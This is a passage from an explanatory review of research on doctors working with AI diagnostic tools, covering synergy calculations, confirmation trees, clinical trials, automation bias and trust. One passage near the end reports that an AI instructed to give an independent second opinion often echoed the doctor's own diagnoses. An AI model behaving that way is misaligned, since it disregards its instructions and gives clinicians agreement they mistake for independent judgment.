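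The colitis study shows that people can achieve synergy even if they use advice poorly. Clinicians rejected 345 correct answers from the AI and adopted only 174, but they correctly overruled it 494 times. The colonoscopy figures are weaker evidence about reliance, because the doctors made their assisted diagnoses at least two weeks after their unaided ones, so some changes that look like responses to the AI may be ordinary inconsistency.

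### When agreed answers change

The arithmetic so far assumes that nobody changes an answer on which person and AI agree. If she corrects a shared mistake in a share s of all cases and abandons a shared right answer in a share t, then

assisted − AI = bk − a(1 − r) + s − t.

In the spine X-ray study, doctors made 288 decisions, in which they corrected 10 mistakes they had shared with the AI and abandoned 16 right answers they had shared with it. They were still 9 points more accurate than without help, because they handled disagreements with the AI well. The study used only 12 X-ray images, so the gain may not carry over to other images.

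Conversation with an AI gives people more chance to correct shared mistakes. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed how 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with one of two language models. People alone were right 55.5% of the time. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 71% alone, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, scored 39%. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that chatting with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and chatting with Llama raised it by 16. They call these gains over the unaided person "synergy". The term usually means doing better than both the person and the AI alone, and people with either model did that too.

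People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. They could not have done this just by choosing between its answer and their own. For example, a student might use the AI's explanation of a formula to find an error that neither had noticed.

Riedl and Weidmann ran the same analysis on an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's answer and an explanation but could not reply. Assisted people did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong. They achieved only 21 to 38% of the gain available from always choosing the right answer. The contrast suggests that some of the shortfall in the pooled experiments arises because people could not reply to the AI, though the two datasets also differed in their participants, questions and AI systems. The conversation experiment used questions with an answer key, so it cannot show whether talking to an AI improves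 a contested moral decision.

### Why no fixed rule guarantees a gain

Having a formula combine the two opinions, instead of the person, would not reliably solve the problem without further information. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They assume that the person and the AI each give a calibrated probability, meaning that of all the patients to whom a doctor gives a 60% chance of disease, 60% have it. A fixed rule then turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no. They show that unless the rule in effect always follows the same one of the two, it will do worse than both in some possible situation.

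Take the rule "follow whoever is more confident" and 24 patients, of whom 6 are ill:

| Patients | Ill? | Doctor's probability | AI's probability | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | 60% | 30% | "healthy", wrong |
| 2 | no | 60% | 0% | "healthy", right |
| 7 | no | 0% | 30% | "healthy", right |
| 3 | yes | 30% | 60% | "healthy", wrong |
| 2 | no | 0% | 60% | "healthy", right |
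| 7 | no | 30% | 0% | "healthy", right |

The AI and the doctor are both perfectly calibrated, and each alone is right about 19 of the 24 patients. The rule is right about only 18, because it misses everyone who is ill. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same result. Of all the patients to whom the AI gives 30%, 30% are ill, but those to whom the doctor also gives 60% are all ill. A hospital with records of both probabilities and the outcomes could find this pattern and use it to diagnose all 24 patients correctly.

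The theorem concerns guarantees, so it does not rule out synergy in a particular hospital. It covers yes-or-no decisions in which all errors count equally, and it does not assume that the person and the AI make independent mistakes or that anyone has data on how their answers relate. An exception is that it is safe to follow whichever of them is completely certain, because a calibrated forecaster who gives 0% or 100% is never wrong. Very high confidence isn't enough, because even a calibrated 95% may be far off in the cases where the other disagrees. Peng and colleagues suggest that one could make the decisions and the other override only obvious mistakes.

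Campagner and colleagues respond that people don't have to follow a fixed rule, because they can use details of the case. A dermatologist who disagrees with the AI can examine the mole again. The theorem's assumptions don't hold in that situation, but the second look produces synergy only if it helps her tell whether she or the AI is wrong.

Methods that combine separate human and AI judgments have had some success. The Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone* reports that weighting the judgments by confidence can outperform either alone, even in tasks where the AI is better than people. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups of human experts and AI systems diagnosed cases more accurately than groups of only people or only AI. But a formula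 that weighs several opinions can produce a diagnosis that the responsible doctor rejected, which is a problem where a person must approve the decision.

### Letting a second person break ties

In a hybrid confirmation tree, at least one person supports every final answer, but nobody has to judge the AI's advice. A person and an AI decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie, also without seeing the AI's answer. *Confirmation trees* proposed the method in 2023 to improve accuracy while keeping people in control.

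If each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability q and all three make independent mistakes, the tree's accuracy is

pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp.

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second agrees with her, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. With p = 0.69 and q = 0.77, the tree would be right about 81% of the time, four points more than the AI alone.

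Real mistakes are not independent, because a case that misleads one person and the AI often misleads another person too. In the ten datasets of *Beyond AI advice*, the tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where the AI was right, but rejected the AI's answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. If these figures replace r and k in the earlier example, the tree's accuracy is 56 + 0.71 × 21 + 0.47 × 13, or about 77%. That is better than the assisted person's 73.5% but no better than the AI alone.

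In a direct comparison, Berger and colleagues found the tree more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27. They calculated the tree's results by pairing unaided judgments that people had already made. Real tiebreakers would know that someone had disagreed with the AI and might decide differently.

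The tree often fails to beat the AI. In a separate analysis of six datasets, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (*The hybrid confirmation tree*, 2026) found that it did worse than the AI alone in every one. It beat a majority vote of three people in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, and needed 28 to 44% fewer human judgments. They calculate that the tree can beat both the AI and the majority vote when people and AI are about equally accurate and do not make too many of the same mistakes.

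The tree takes more human effort than ordinary advice because it needed a second person in 20 to 49% of cases, whereas an assisted person decides alone. Ferrario and colleagues argue that researchers should weigh any gain in accuracy against the effort it takes, which the usual definition of synergy leaves out. In a clinic with one dermatologist, getting a second opinion on a third of the moles may be impractical. In breast screening, where European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, the tree would save work.

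The tree's accuracy also depends on the tiebreaker. When the tiebreaker was among the least accurate third of people, the tree did 1 to 3 points worse than advice. It also did worse than some forms of advice in the hotel-review task, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time and the AI 87%. A tiebreaker who is little better than a coin flip rejects many of the AI's correct answers, and people in that task did better when they saw the AI's answer along with a statement of how accurate it was.

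The tree's most worrying weakness for high-stakes decisions is that, when the AI was wrong, it was right about 12 percentage points less often than people who received advice. It was right about 10 points more often than they were when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time, so it did better overall. But if errors in cases the AI gets wrong did more than about three times as much harm as other errors, ordinary advice would do less harm on these averages.

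A hospital can reduce one kind of error by adjusting how readily the AI reports a disease. At one extreme, the AI reports cancer in every patient, so the tree's result is cancer if either doctor diagnoses it. At the other extreme, the AI never reports cancer, so the result is cancer only if both doctors diagnose it. Settings in between let the hospital accept more false alarms to miss fewer cancers.

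## Experiments with doctors on written cases and images

Most experiments with doctors use vignettes, written descriptions of a patient that already include the history, examination findings and test results. Every participant can judge the same patient, and researchers can score each answer against a known diagnosis. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave doctors up to ten difficult kidney cases to measure how much GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, improved their diagnoses.

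The REFINe trial had 97 participants. Three quarters were kidney specialists, and about nine in ten came from France. The trial randomly assigned 44 of them to work without AI. The other 53 answered each case alone, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could change their answers. The suggestions were prepared in advance and were the same for everyone, and participants could not ask the model anything. Participants could list three diagnoses per case, and an answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among them.

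The unaided doctors were right 37.2% of the time, the assisted doctors 57.5% and GPT-5 alone 77.1%. Assistance raised the doctors' accuracy by about 20 percentage points, but they were still about 20 points less accurate than the model. The gain was similar, from 33.0% to 51.5%, when only the diagnosis that doctors listed first was counted. The assisted doctors spent no more time on their cases than the unaided doctors and were slightly more confident in their answers.

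### Where the kidney doctors lost ground

In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Of the 69 answers that doctors had right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. Under-reliance on GPT-5 caused far more errors than over-reliance.

The 69 right first answers made up 25.4% of the group's total, so the group gave about 270 answers, and the 93 missed corrections lowered its accuracy by about 34 percentage points. But the doctors' final accuracy was only 20 points below GPT-5's. If the model was as accurate on these answers as it was overall, the doctors must have offset the other 14 points by being right where it was wrong. Someone who chose the right answer whenever either the doctor or GPT-5 had it would have scored about 90%. The doctors had useful knowledge that GPT-5 lacked, but in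 many cases they also kept their own answer when they should have changed it.

The figure of one right answer in 69 changed to a wrong one slightly understates how often bad advice misled the doctors, because the 69 include answers with which GPT-5 agreed. By the same rough arithmetic, GPT-5 made a wrong suggestion for fewer than 40 of the doctors' right answers. One mistake in 40 is still a low rate, but there were too few cases to estimate it precisely.

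Doctors in the AI group got only 25.4% of their first answers right, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI, even though both groups faced the same task at that point. The doctors who expected help may have put less effort into their first answers, or weaker doctors may have been assigned to that group by chance. Either way, the 20-point difference between the groups is a fairer measure of GPT-5's benefit than the assisted doctors' 32-point improvement on their first answers.

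Bentegeac and colleagues call the 93 missed corrections a failure of uptake, and cite interviews in which doctors described checking an AI's output against what they already believed. They suggest that training might help, citing a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country. In that trial, doctors who had taken a course in AI literacy scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one.

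### The earlier trials

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the best-known trial of this kind, found almost no benefit from assistance. In late 2023, the researchers gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases. All the doctors could use their usual references, such as Google and the medical encyclopaedia UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training.

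Graders awarded points for reasoning, not just for a correct diagnosis. Doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −4 to +8 points. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. After statistical adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the doctors without AI. The interval for that difference is wide, from 2 to 30 points, because the model answered each case only three times.

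Some of GPT-4's lead may have come from how the researchers used it. They wrote and refined a prompt that contained the whole case and all the questions, while the doctors wrote their own prompts, and a quarter of the doctors had used such a model once or never. The scoring also rewarded complete lists of findings for and against each diagnosis, which a language model produces easily and a doctor with ten minutes per case may not write out. The result is good evidence that giving doctors access to a chatbot does little by itself, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 would have picked the right diagnosis much more often than they did.

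*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff and colleagues, 2025) used harder cases and a simpler score. Twenty doctors listed the most likely diagnoses for 302 puzzling cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published for teaching. They first worked unaided, then revised their lists using either search engines and standard references, or those plus a language model that Google had adapted for diagnosis. Their top ten included the correct diagnosis about a third of the time unaided, 44.4% of the time with search and references, and 51.7% when they also had the model. The model alone reached 59.1%. Everett and colleagues also found that assisted doctors did better than unaided ones but worse than the AI alone, in a trial that mainly compared ways of dividing the work.

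### How radiologists weigh an AI's prediction

These trials measured how often doctors ignored good advice, but not why. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) studied doctors' reasoning in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They asked professional radiologists to estimate the probability of various abnormalities from chest X-rays, and varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history. The history improved the radiologists' judgments, but the AI's predictions helped in some cases and did harm in others.

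Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with those of an ideal reasoner and found two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same image.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how these mistakes interact. If the radiologist's evidence and the AI's are independent once the patient's true condition is given, then

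odds after = odds before × L(own) × L(AI),

where each L is the number of times more likely that piece of evidence is in a patient with the disease than in one without it.

Suppose one patient in ten has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is nine times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, which brings the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI then reports pneumonia, and its report is also nine times as likely if the patient has it. If the shadow and the report are independent evidence, the odds become 9 to 1, or 90%. If the radiologist gives the report only half the weight it deserves, she multiplies the odds by 3, the square root of 9, and arrives at 3 to 1, or 75%, so she is less confident than she should be.

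But suppose the AI based its prediction on the same shadow she had already seen. The prediction adds no new information, so the right answer is still 50%. Her 75% is too high because she has counted part of the same evidence twice. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would correct their answers in the first situation and make them worse in the second. They would need to know what the AI based its prediction on, and an ordinary probability score doesn't include that information.

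Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist assisted by the AI. The cases given to the AI would then have no human in the loop.

### Trials in which doctors kept up with the AI

Doctors assisted by AI don't always do worse than AI alone. Goh and colleagues' second trial with GPT-4, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), studied decisions about treatment and further tests instead of diagnosis. Ninety-two doctors worked on five cases in which new information arrived in stages. Experts had agreed beforehand which answers would earn points.

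Doctors with GPT-4 and their usual references scored 43.0%, and doctors with only the references scored 35.7%. The adjusted gain was 6.5 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.2. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the assisted doctors. The interval for that difference runs from 9 points higher for the model to 7 points higher for the assisted doctors, so either could in fact be better.

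The model's lead over doctors without AI was also smaller, at 7.3 points, and the interval just included zero. When the AI is only slightly better than doctors, an assisted doctor can match its performance while still rejecting much of its advice.

Doctors with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case, and longer answers tended to earn more points. When the researchers adjusted for length, the gain from using GPT-4 shrank from 6.5 to 3.7 points. Graders did not deduct points for wrong answers, so adding a harmful step to a good plan did not lower a doctor's score. In a separate rating, potential harm was similar in both groups, with severe harm possible in 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it.

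Conversations with a simulated patient gave a similar result. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and a language model playing the patient. In 140 of them, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. After adjustment, doctors named the correct diagnosis among their top three in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it. The researchers found no significant difference between assisted doctors and the AI alone, but with 13 doctors they could have missed a large difference.

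The assistant appeared to help most with the hardest cases, where doctors did 44 points better with it, while on the easiest they did 8 points worse. Part of that contrast probably arose because the researchers called a case hard if the unaided doctors did badly on it. Some cases may have counted as hard only because those few doctors were unlucky, which would make the assistant look more helpful than it was. The trial also used versions of GPT-4o both to play the patient and to run the assistant, which may have made the patient's answers unusually easy for the assistant to interpret. One of the researchers worked for the company that makes the assistant.

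The same trial shows how easy it is to overestimate over-reliance on AI. The AI's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the assisted consultations, and doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of them (57%). But the AI also ran in the background of the unaided consultations, where doctors couldn't see its suggestions. It was wrong in 47 of those, and doctors made the same mistake in 19 (40%). Some wrong diagnoses are tempting to anyone who hears the symptoms. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with an interval from −3 to 37, so Cusacovich and colleagues could not establish that the AI had misled anyone. Experiments that deliberately give people wrong advice can measure over-reliance more directly.

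Even allowing for that, showing doctors a wrong suggestion seems to have been more dangerous here than in the kidney trial. The kidney doctors had committed to an answer before they saw GPT-5's, whereas the family doctors saw suggestions while still forming an opinion. Committing first may help doctors keep their right answers but, for the same reason, make them slower to give up wrong ones.

### Combining separate diagnoses

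Zöller and colleagues (2025) got the best results by combining diagnoses from doctors and AI, without showing the doctors any advice. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, they used more than 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses that doctors had already written for 2,133 cases. They had five language models diagnose the same cases, then used a formula to combine the doctors' and models' lists. The mixed groups beat single doctors and single models. They also beat groups of only people or only AI, as the Max Planck Society reported.

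A simple rule of this kind gives a diagnosis one point if it comes first on a list, half a point if it comes second, a third of a point if it comes third, and so on. Suppose one doctor lists tuberculosis first, another lists lymphoma first and the AI lists lupus first, but all three lists have sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that can resemble any of the others, in second place. Sarcoidosis gets one and a half points and the others get one each, so sarcoidosis becomes the group's diagnosis even though it was first on none of the lists.

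Zöller and colleagues attribute the gain to doctors and models making different kinds of mistakes. When a model missed the diagnosis, a doctor often got it right. The kidney trial also suggests that doctors have knowledge that goes unused. The formula could use that knowledge because no doctor had to decide whether to believe the AI. However, the cases came with a known diagnosis and a long list of opinions, both of which a doctor at a bedside usually lacks.

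### What doctors could look up

The five trials that compared assisted doctors with the AI alone on written or spoken cases differ in a way that affects their results. In some, the doctors without AI could look things up, and in others they could not:

| Trial | Doctors without AI could use | Gain from AI, in points | AI alone ahead of assisted doctors by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | Google, UpToDate | 2 | 16 |
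| Goh and colleagues, treatment | Google, UpToDate | 6.5 | 1 |
| McDuff and colleagues | search engines, references | 7 | 7 |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | nothing | 12 | no clear difference |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | nothing | 20 | 20 |

The gain was largest where the comparison group had no other resources to consult. Five trials with different cases and scores can't settle whether that lack explains the larger gain, but it plausibly does, because a model supplies some information that a doctor could have found in a reference book. Bentegeac and colleagues name the lack of competing resources as a likely reason for their positive result. A hospital whose doctors already use good references would probably gain less than 20 points.

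None of the five trials used a model from 2026. Newer models probably do better alone, but doctors would not necessarily accept more of their advice.

References matter just as much to the most striking claim about AI diagnosis, which comes from Microsoft. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) reported in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* that the company's system, MAI-DxO, was four times as accurate as experienced doctors. They used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. Another language model, which has the complete file, reveals only what the doctor or AI asks for, and makes up a plausible result if they order a test the real patient never had.

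MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading theory, and the other two watch costs and check for errors. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model alone focused on a possible reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong. With the five roles, the same model considered poisons within the hospital, which led to a question about hand sanitiser and a cheap test that confirmed the diagnosis.

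Depending on its settings, the system diagnosed about 80 to 86% of the cases correctly. The 21 doctors, who worked on the 56 newest cases, averaged 19.9%. They were all generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and in practice they would have referred many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues also barred them from using search engines, language models and all other online medical sources. This was sensible because a search could have turned up the published answer, but it meant that the doctors had to diagnose very obscure cases from memory.

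*Science* published a peer-reviewed version in October 2026 that addresses part of this objection. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the new figures as 83% for MAI-DxO, 36% for doctors with textbooks and online references, and 22% for doctors without them. The references raised the doctors' accuracy by 14 points and cut the AI's advantage from about four times their accuracy to just over twice, which matches the description in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%, so its lead does not depend entirely on rare diseases.

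Both versions compare MAI-DxO with doctors working without it. The comparison is strong evidence that an AI can diagnose more accurately than a lone generalist when each must seek out the facts. It does not show how well a doctor would do with MAI-DxO's help, or whether the system would beat a hospital team that includes specialists.

### What the cases leave out

The writer of a vignette has already decided which facts matter. A real patient may forget a medicine, play down her drinking or mention the important symptom only as she is leaving. Dominic King of Microsoft AI, a doctor whose team is developing MAI-DxO, told Reuters, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." Microsoft's test improves on vignettes by making the doctor or AI ask for information, but the answers from the simulated file are always clear and in clinical language.

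Written cases can leave out what a doctor would see and hear. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) notes that the AI in that test worked from text alone, whereas clinicians have to take in images, sounds and nonverbal cues. If a patient says she is fine but is breathing fast and gripping the bed, her doctor can notice signs that may never reach the written record. Removing such cues from a test handicaps the doctor more than the AI, because only the doctor would have used them.

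A vignette usually has one correct diagnosis, and the patient is nearly always ill. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of their 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they could not measure false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people see their doctors about headaches and five of them have a brain tumour. An AI that finds all five but also suspects a tumour in one in 20 of the others would score 100% on a test made up only of tumour cases, but it would send about 50 of these 1,000 people for needless scans.

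The choice of score can also hide a weakness in the early stages of a diagnosis, when a doctor has to keep several possibilities open. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (April 2026) describes a study by Rao and colleagues in which models named the final diagnosis accurately but did worse at listing the diseases that might explain the symptoms. An AI that diagnoses accurately once test results are in may therefore be less useful for deciding which tests to order. However, in the test that Michigan Public covered the same month, a newer model did much better than its predecessors at listing possible diseases.

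These experiments also mostly leave out patients' wishes. The 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues came closest to including them, because the best treatment depends on the patient. Its discussion gives the example of a two-centimetre lung nodule found by chance. An immediate biopsy may be right for a patient who is unlikely to return, a scan for one who dreads invasive procedures, and simply watching the nodule for one with a short time to live. A panel can award points for mentioning these considerations, but it can't know how a particular patient would weigh them, and the patient in a written case can't disagree with the plan.

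Finally, a wrong answer on a vignette has no consequences for a patient or doctor, and the kidney doctors took part unpaid and in their own time. With a real patient, they might have checked GPT-5's suggestions more carefully and accepted more of the good ones. They might equally have stuck to their own opinion, because a doctor may find it easier to defend her own mistake than one she copied from a machine. A correct answer also doesn't improve a patient's health if the treatment would have been the same without it, or if the patient never comes back for the results, so only trials with real patients can measure the effect on health.

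## Experiments on trust, division of roles and explanations

The kidney doctors rejected about half of the advice that could have corrected their mistakes, which suggests that doctors should trust AI more, as long as they can still recognise bad advice. Some researchers have tested this by planting errors in an AI's output, so that they know which suggestions a careful doctor should reject.

### Planted errors

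In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on language models, including how to judge their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o as well as their usual references. Half of them received the model's unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers put clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

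Doctors given the unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the suggestions with planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 20. These scores average all six cases, although errors were planted in only three. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the unadjusted gap in the affected cases was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the harm to those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

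The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. An AI that is wrong in half of all cases is also unrealistic. The result measures how much damage errors do, but a hospital would also need to know how often they occur.

Experience gives some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

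### A heart-sound classifier that stopped working

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI getting steadily worse. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. In fact, they had edited its answers so that it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something had gone wrong.

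Participants were right 81% of the time in the first block, when accepting every AI answer would have given them 90%. By the last block, when the AI was always wrong, their accuracy had fallen to 58%. From the second block on, they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. Because there were only two possible answers, the 42% of answers that participants got wrong in the last block all matched the AI's, though they would have made some of those mistakes without it.

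Only 12.5% of them mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed.

A moderate decline in the AI's accuracy is hard for a doctor to notice. Suppose she is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and they make independent mistakes. They will disagree on about two recordings in ten. If the AI's accuracy drops to 60%, they will disagree on about four in ten, which she could easily put down to a run of difficult cases. At 0%, they would disagree on about eight in ten, so it is more surprising that most participants missed the final collapse.

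Schlicker and colleagues note that hospitals and developers could use monitoring tools to detect such changes across many patients. A doctor who sees ten cases has much less evidence. In the experiment, the whole decline took place in one session, and participants could not see patients' vital signs or other findings that might have exposed the AI's mistakes. But they were not tired or hurried, as hospital doctors often are.

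### Stated trust and actual reliance

Participants in the heart-sound study also rated how much they trusted the AI on a five-point scale. Their average rating fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 while the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to zero. Their confidence in their own answers fell by about the same amount. In the group that answered before seeing the AI's classification, confidence in those first answers fell even though the answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

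These participants never learned the correct answers. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors immediate feedback, but the doctors still did not discard a useless AI classification.

In their first experiment, 105 doctors treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. But the recovery rates were the same in both groups, 70% with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and then saw whether that patient recovered.

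The doctors treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. On average, each doctor treated about ten fewer patients in the second group, so about five patients who would have recovered with the drug stayed ill. Afterwards, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, giving it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, because the drug raised the recovery rate from 20% to 70%.

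In the second experiment, with 118 other doctors, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it. Doctors still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when both ratings should have been zero. A typical doctor treated about 23 "highly sensitive" patients and saw 16 recover, which can make the drug seem effective unless she notices that about five of the seven she left untreated also recovered.

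In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also asked doctors how reliable they thought the AI's labels were, and the average rating was 3.65 out of 5. Neither these ratings nor the doctors' general attitudes to AI predicted how often they gave the drug or how much the labels affected their choices. A hospital that surveys its staff about trust may therefore learn little about whether they check an AI's output.

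The doctors knew nothing about the disease, and a doctor with no other information has good reason to follow an established classification. Vinas and colleagues accept that their results can't fully separate this sensible deference from bias, though they think the recoveries should at least have changed the doctors' ratings of the drug. The experiments also didn't test how doctors would respond to the same labels from a colleague or a blood test, so they don't show that doctors are more credulous about AI than about other sources.

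### Warnings about particular cases

Warnings can help if they tell people which suggestions to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than the others (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

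The trial tested both kinds of information together, so it can't show which one helped. The rating for each case is more likely to have helped, because an overall accuracy figure is the same for good and bad suggestions. Rating the cases may also have been unusually easy, because the researchers had inserted errors that ChatGPT did not make itself. Other models may detect those more easily than a natural mistake that they would all make.

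In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 members of the public to guess whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. Most had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its prediction, while others also saw its overall accuracy, its confidence in that prediction or its accuracy for similar people. The last two helped participants judge when to follow the AI, and accuracy for similar people seemed slightly more useful than confidence. But the researchers chose the cases so that half of the AI's errors came with reassuring figures, and such figures can't warn people about those errors.

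### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Another common proposal is to make the person commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Researchers call this cognitive forcing because it forces her to think about the case herself. Experiments so far provide little evidence that it improves accuracy.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders. Twenty-seven doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and 43 gave their own first. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to work with doctors. It could compare the doctor's diagnoses with its own, point out where they disagreed and criticise each diagnosis, and the doctor could then discuss the case with it. The trial reused the cases and scoring from Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial, in which access to GPT-4 had hardly helped.

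| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with usual references | 75% |
| Doctor judges first | 82% |
| AI judges first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The summary of the paper gives 90% for the AI alone, but this appears to be its median score.)

Both groups clearly did better than doctors with only the usual references. Doctors scored 3 points higher when the AI went first than when they judged first, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6, so the trial did not settle whether the order matters. It had enough doctors to detect a 10-point difference, but a smaller one could still matter to patients. Given the interval, having the doctor judge first is unlikely to have been better by more than about two points. For final diagnoses and next steps, the parts of the score closest to a real decision, doctors did 8.9 points better when the AI went first, with an interval from 1.1 to 16.

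The comparison with the AI alone is also inconclusive. The difference was not statistically significant, but the AI's score came from only 30 answers, so doctors using this system may have matched the AI or fallen a few points short of it.

Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2024 trial to their system's design. This is plausible, but nobody randomly assigned doctors to the old or new system. In the 2024 trial, 32% of participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one.

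Their trial also found that the AI tended to repeat doctors' answers when it gave a second opinion. Doctors who judged first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI was told to disregard the doctor's answers, but it did not always do so. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore give the AI the case without the doctor's diagnosis.

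Judging first did not improve accuracy overall, although Schlicker and colleagues had expected it to help doctors resist a failing AI. In the last block, where every AI answer was wrong, participants who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. This gives no sign that judging first protected them. It may not have harmed them either, because with only 24 people in each group, a rough interval for the difference runs from −2 to 27 points.

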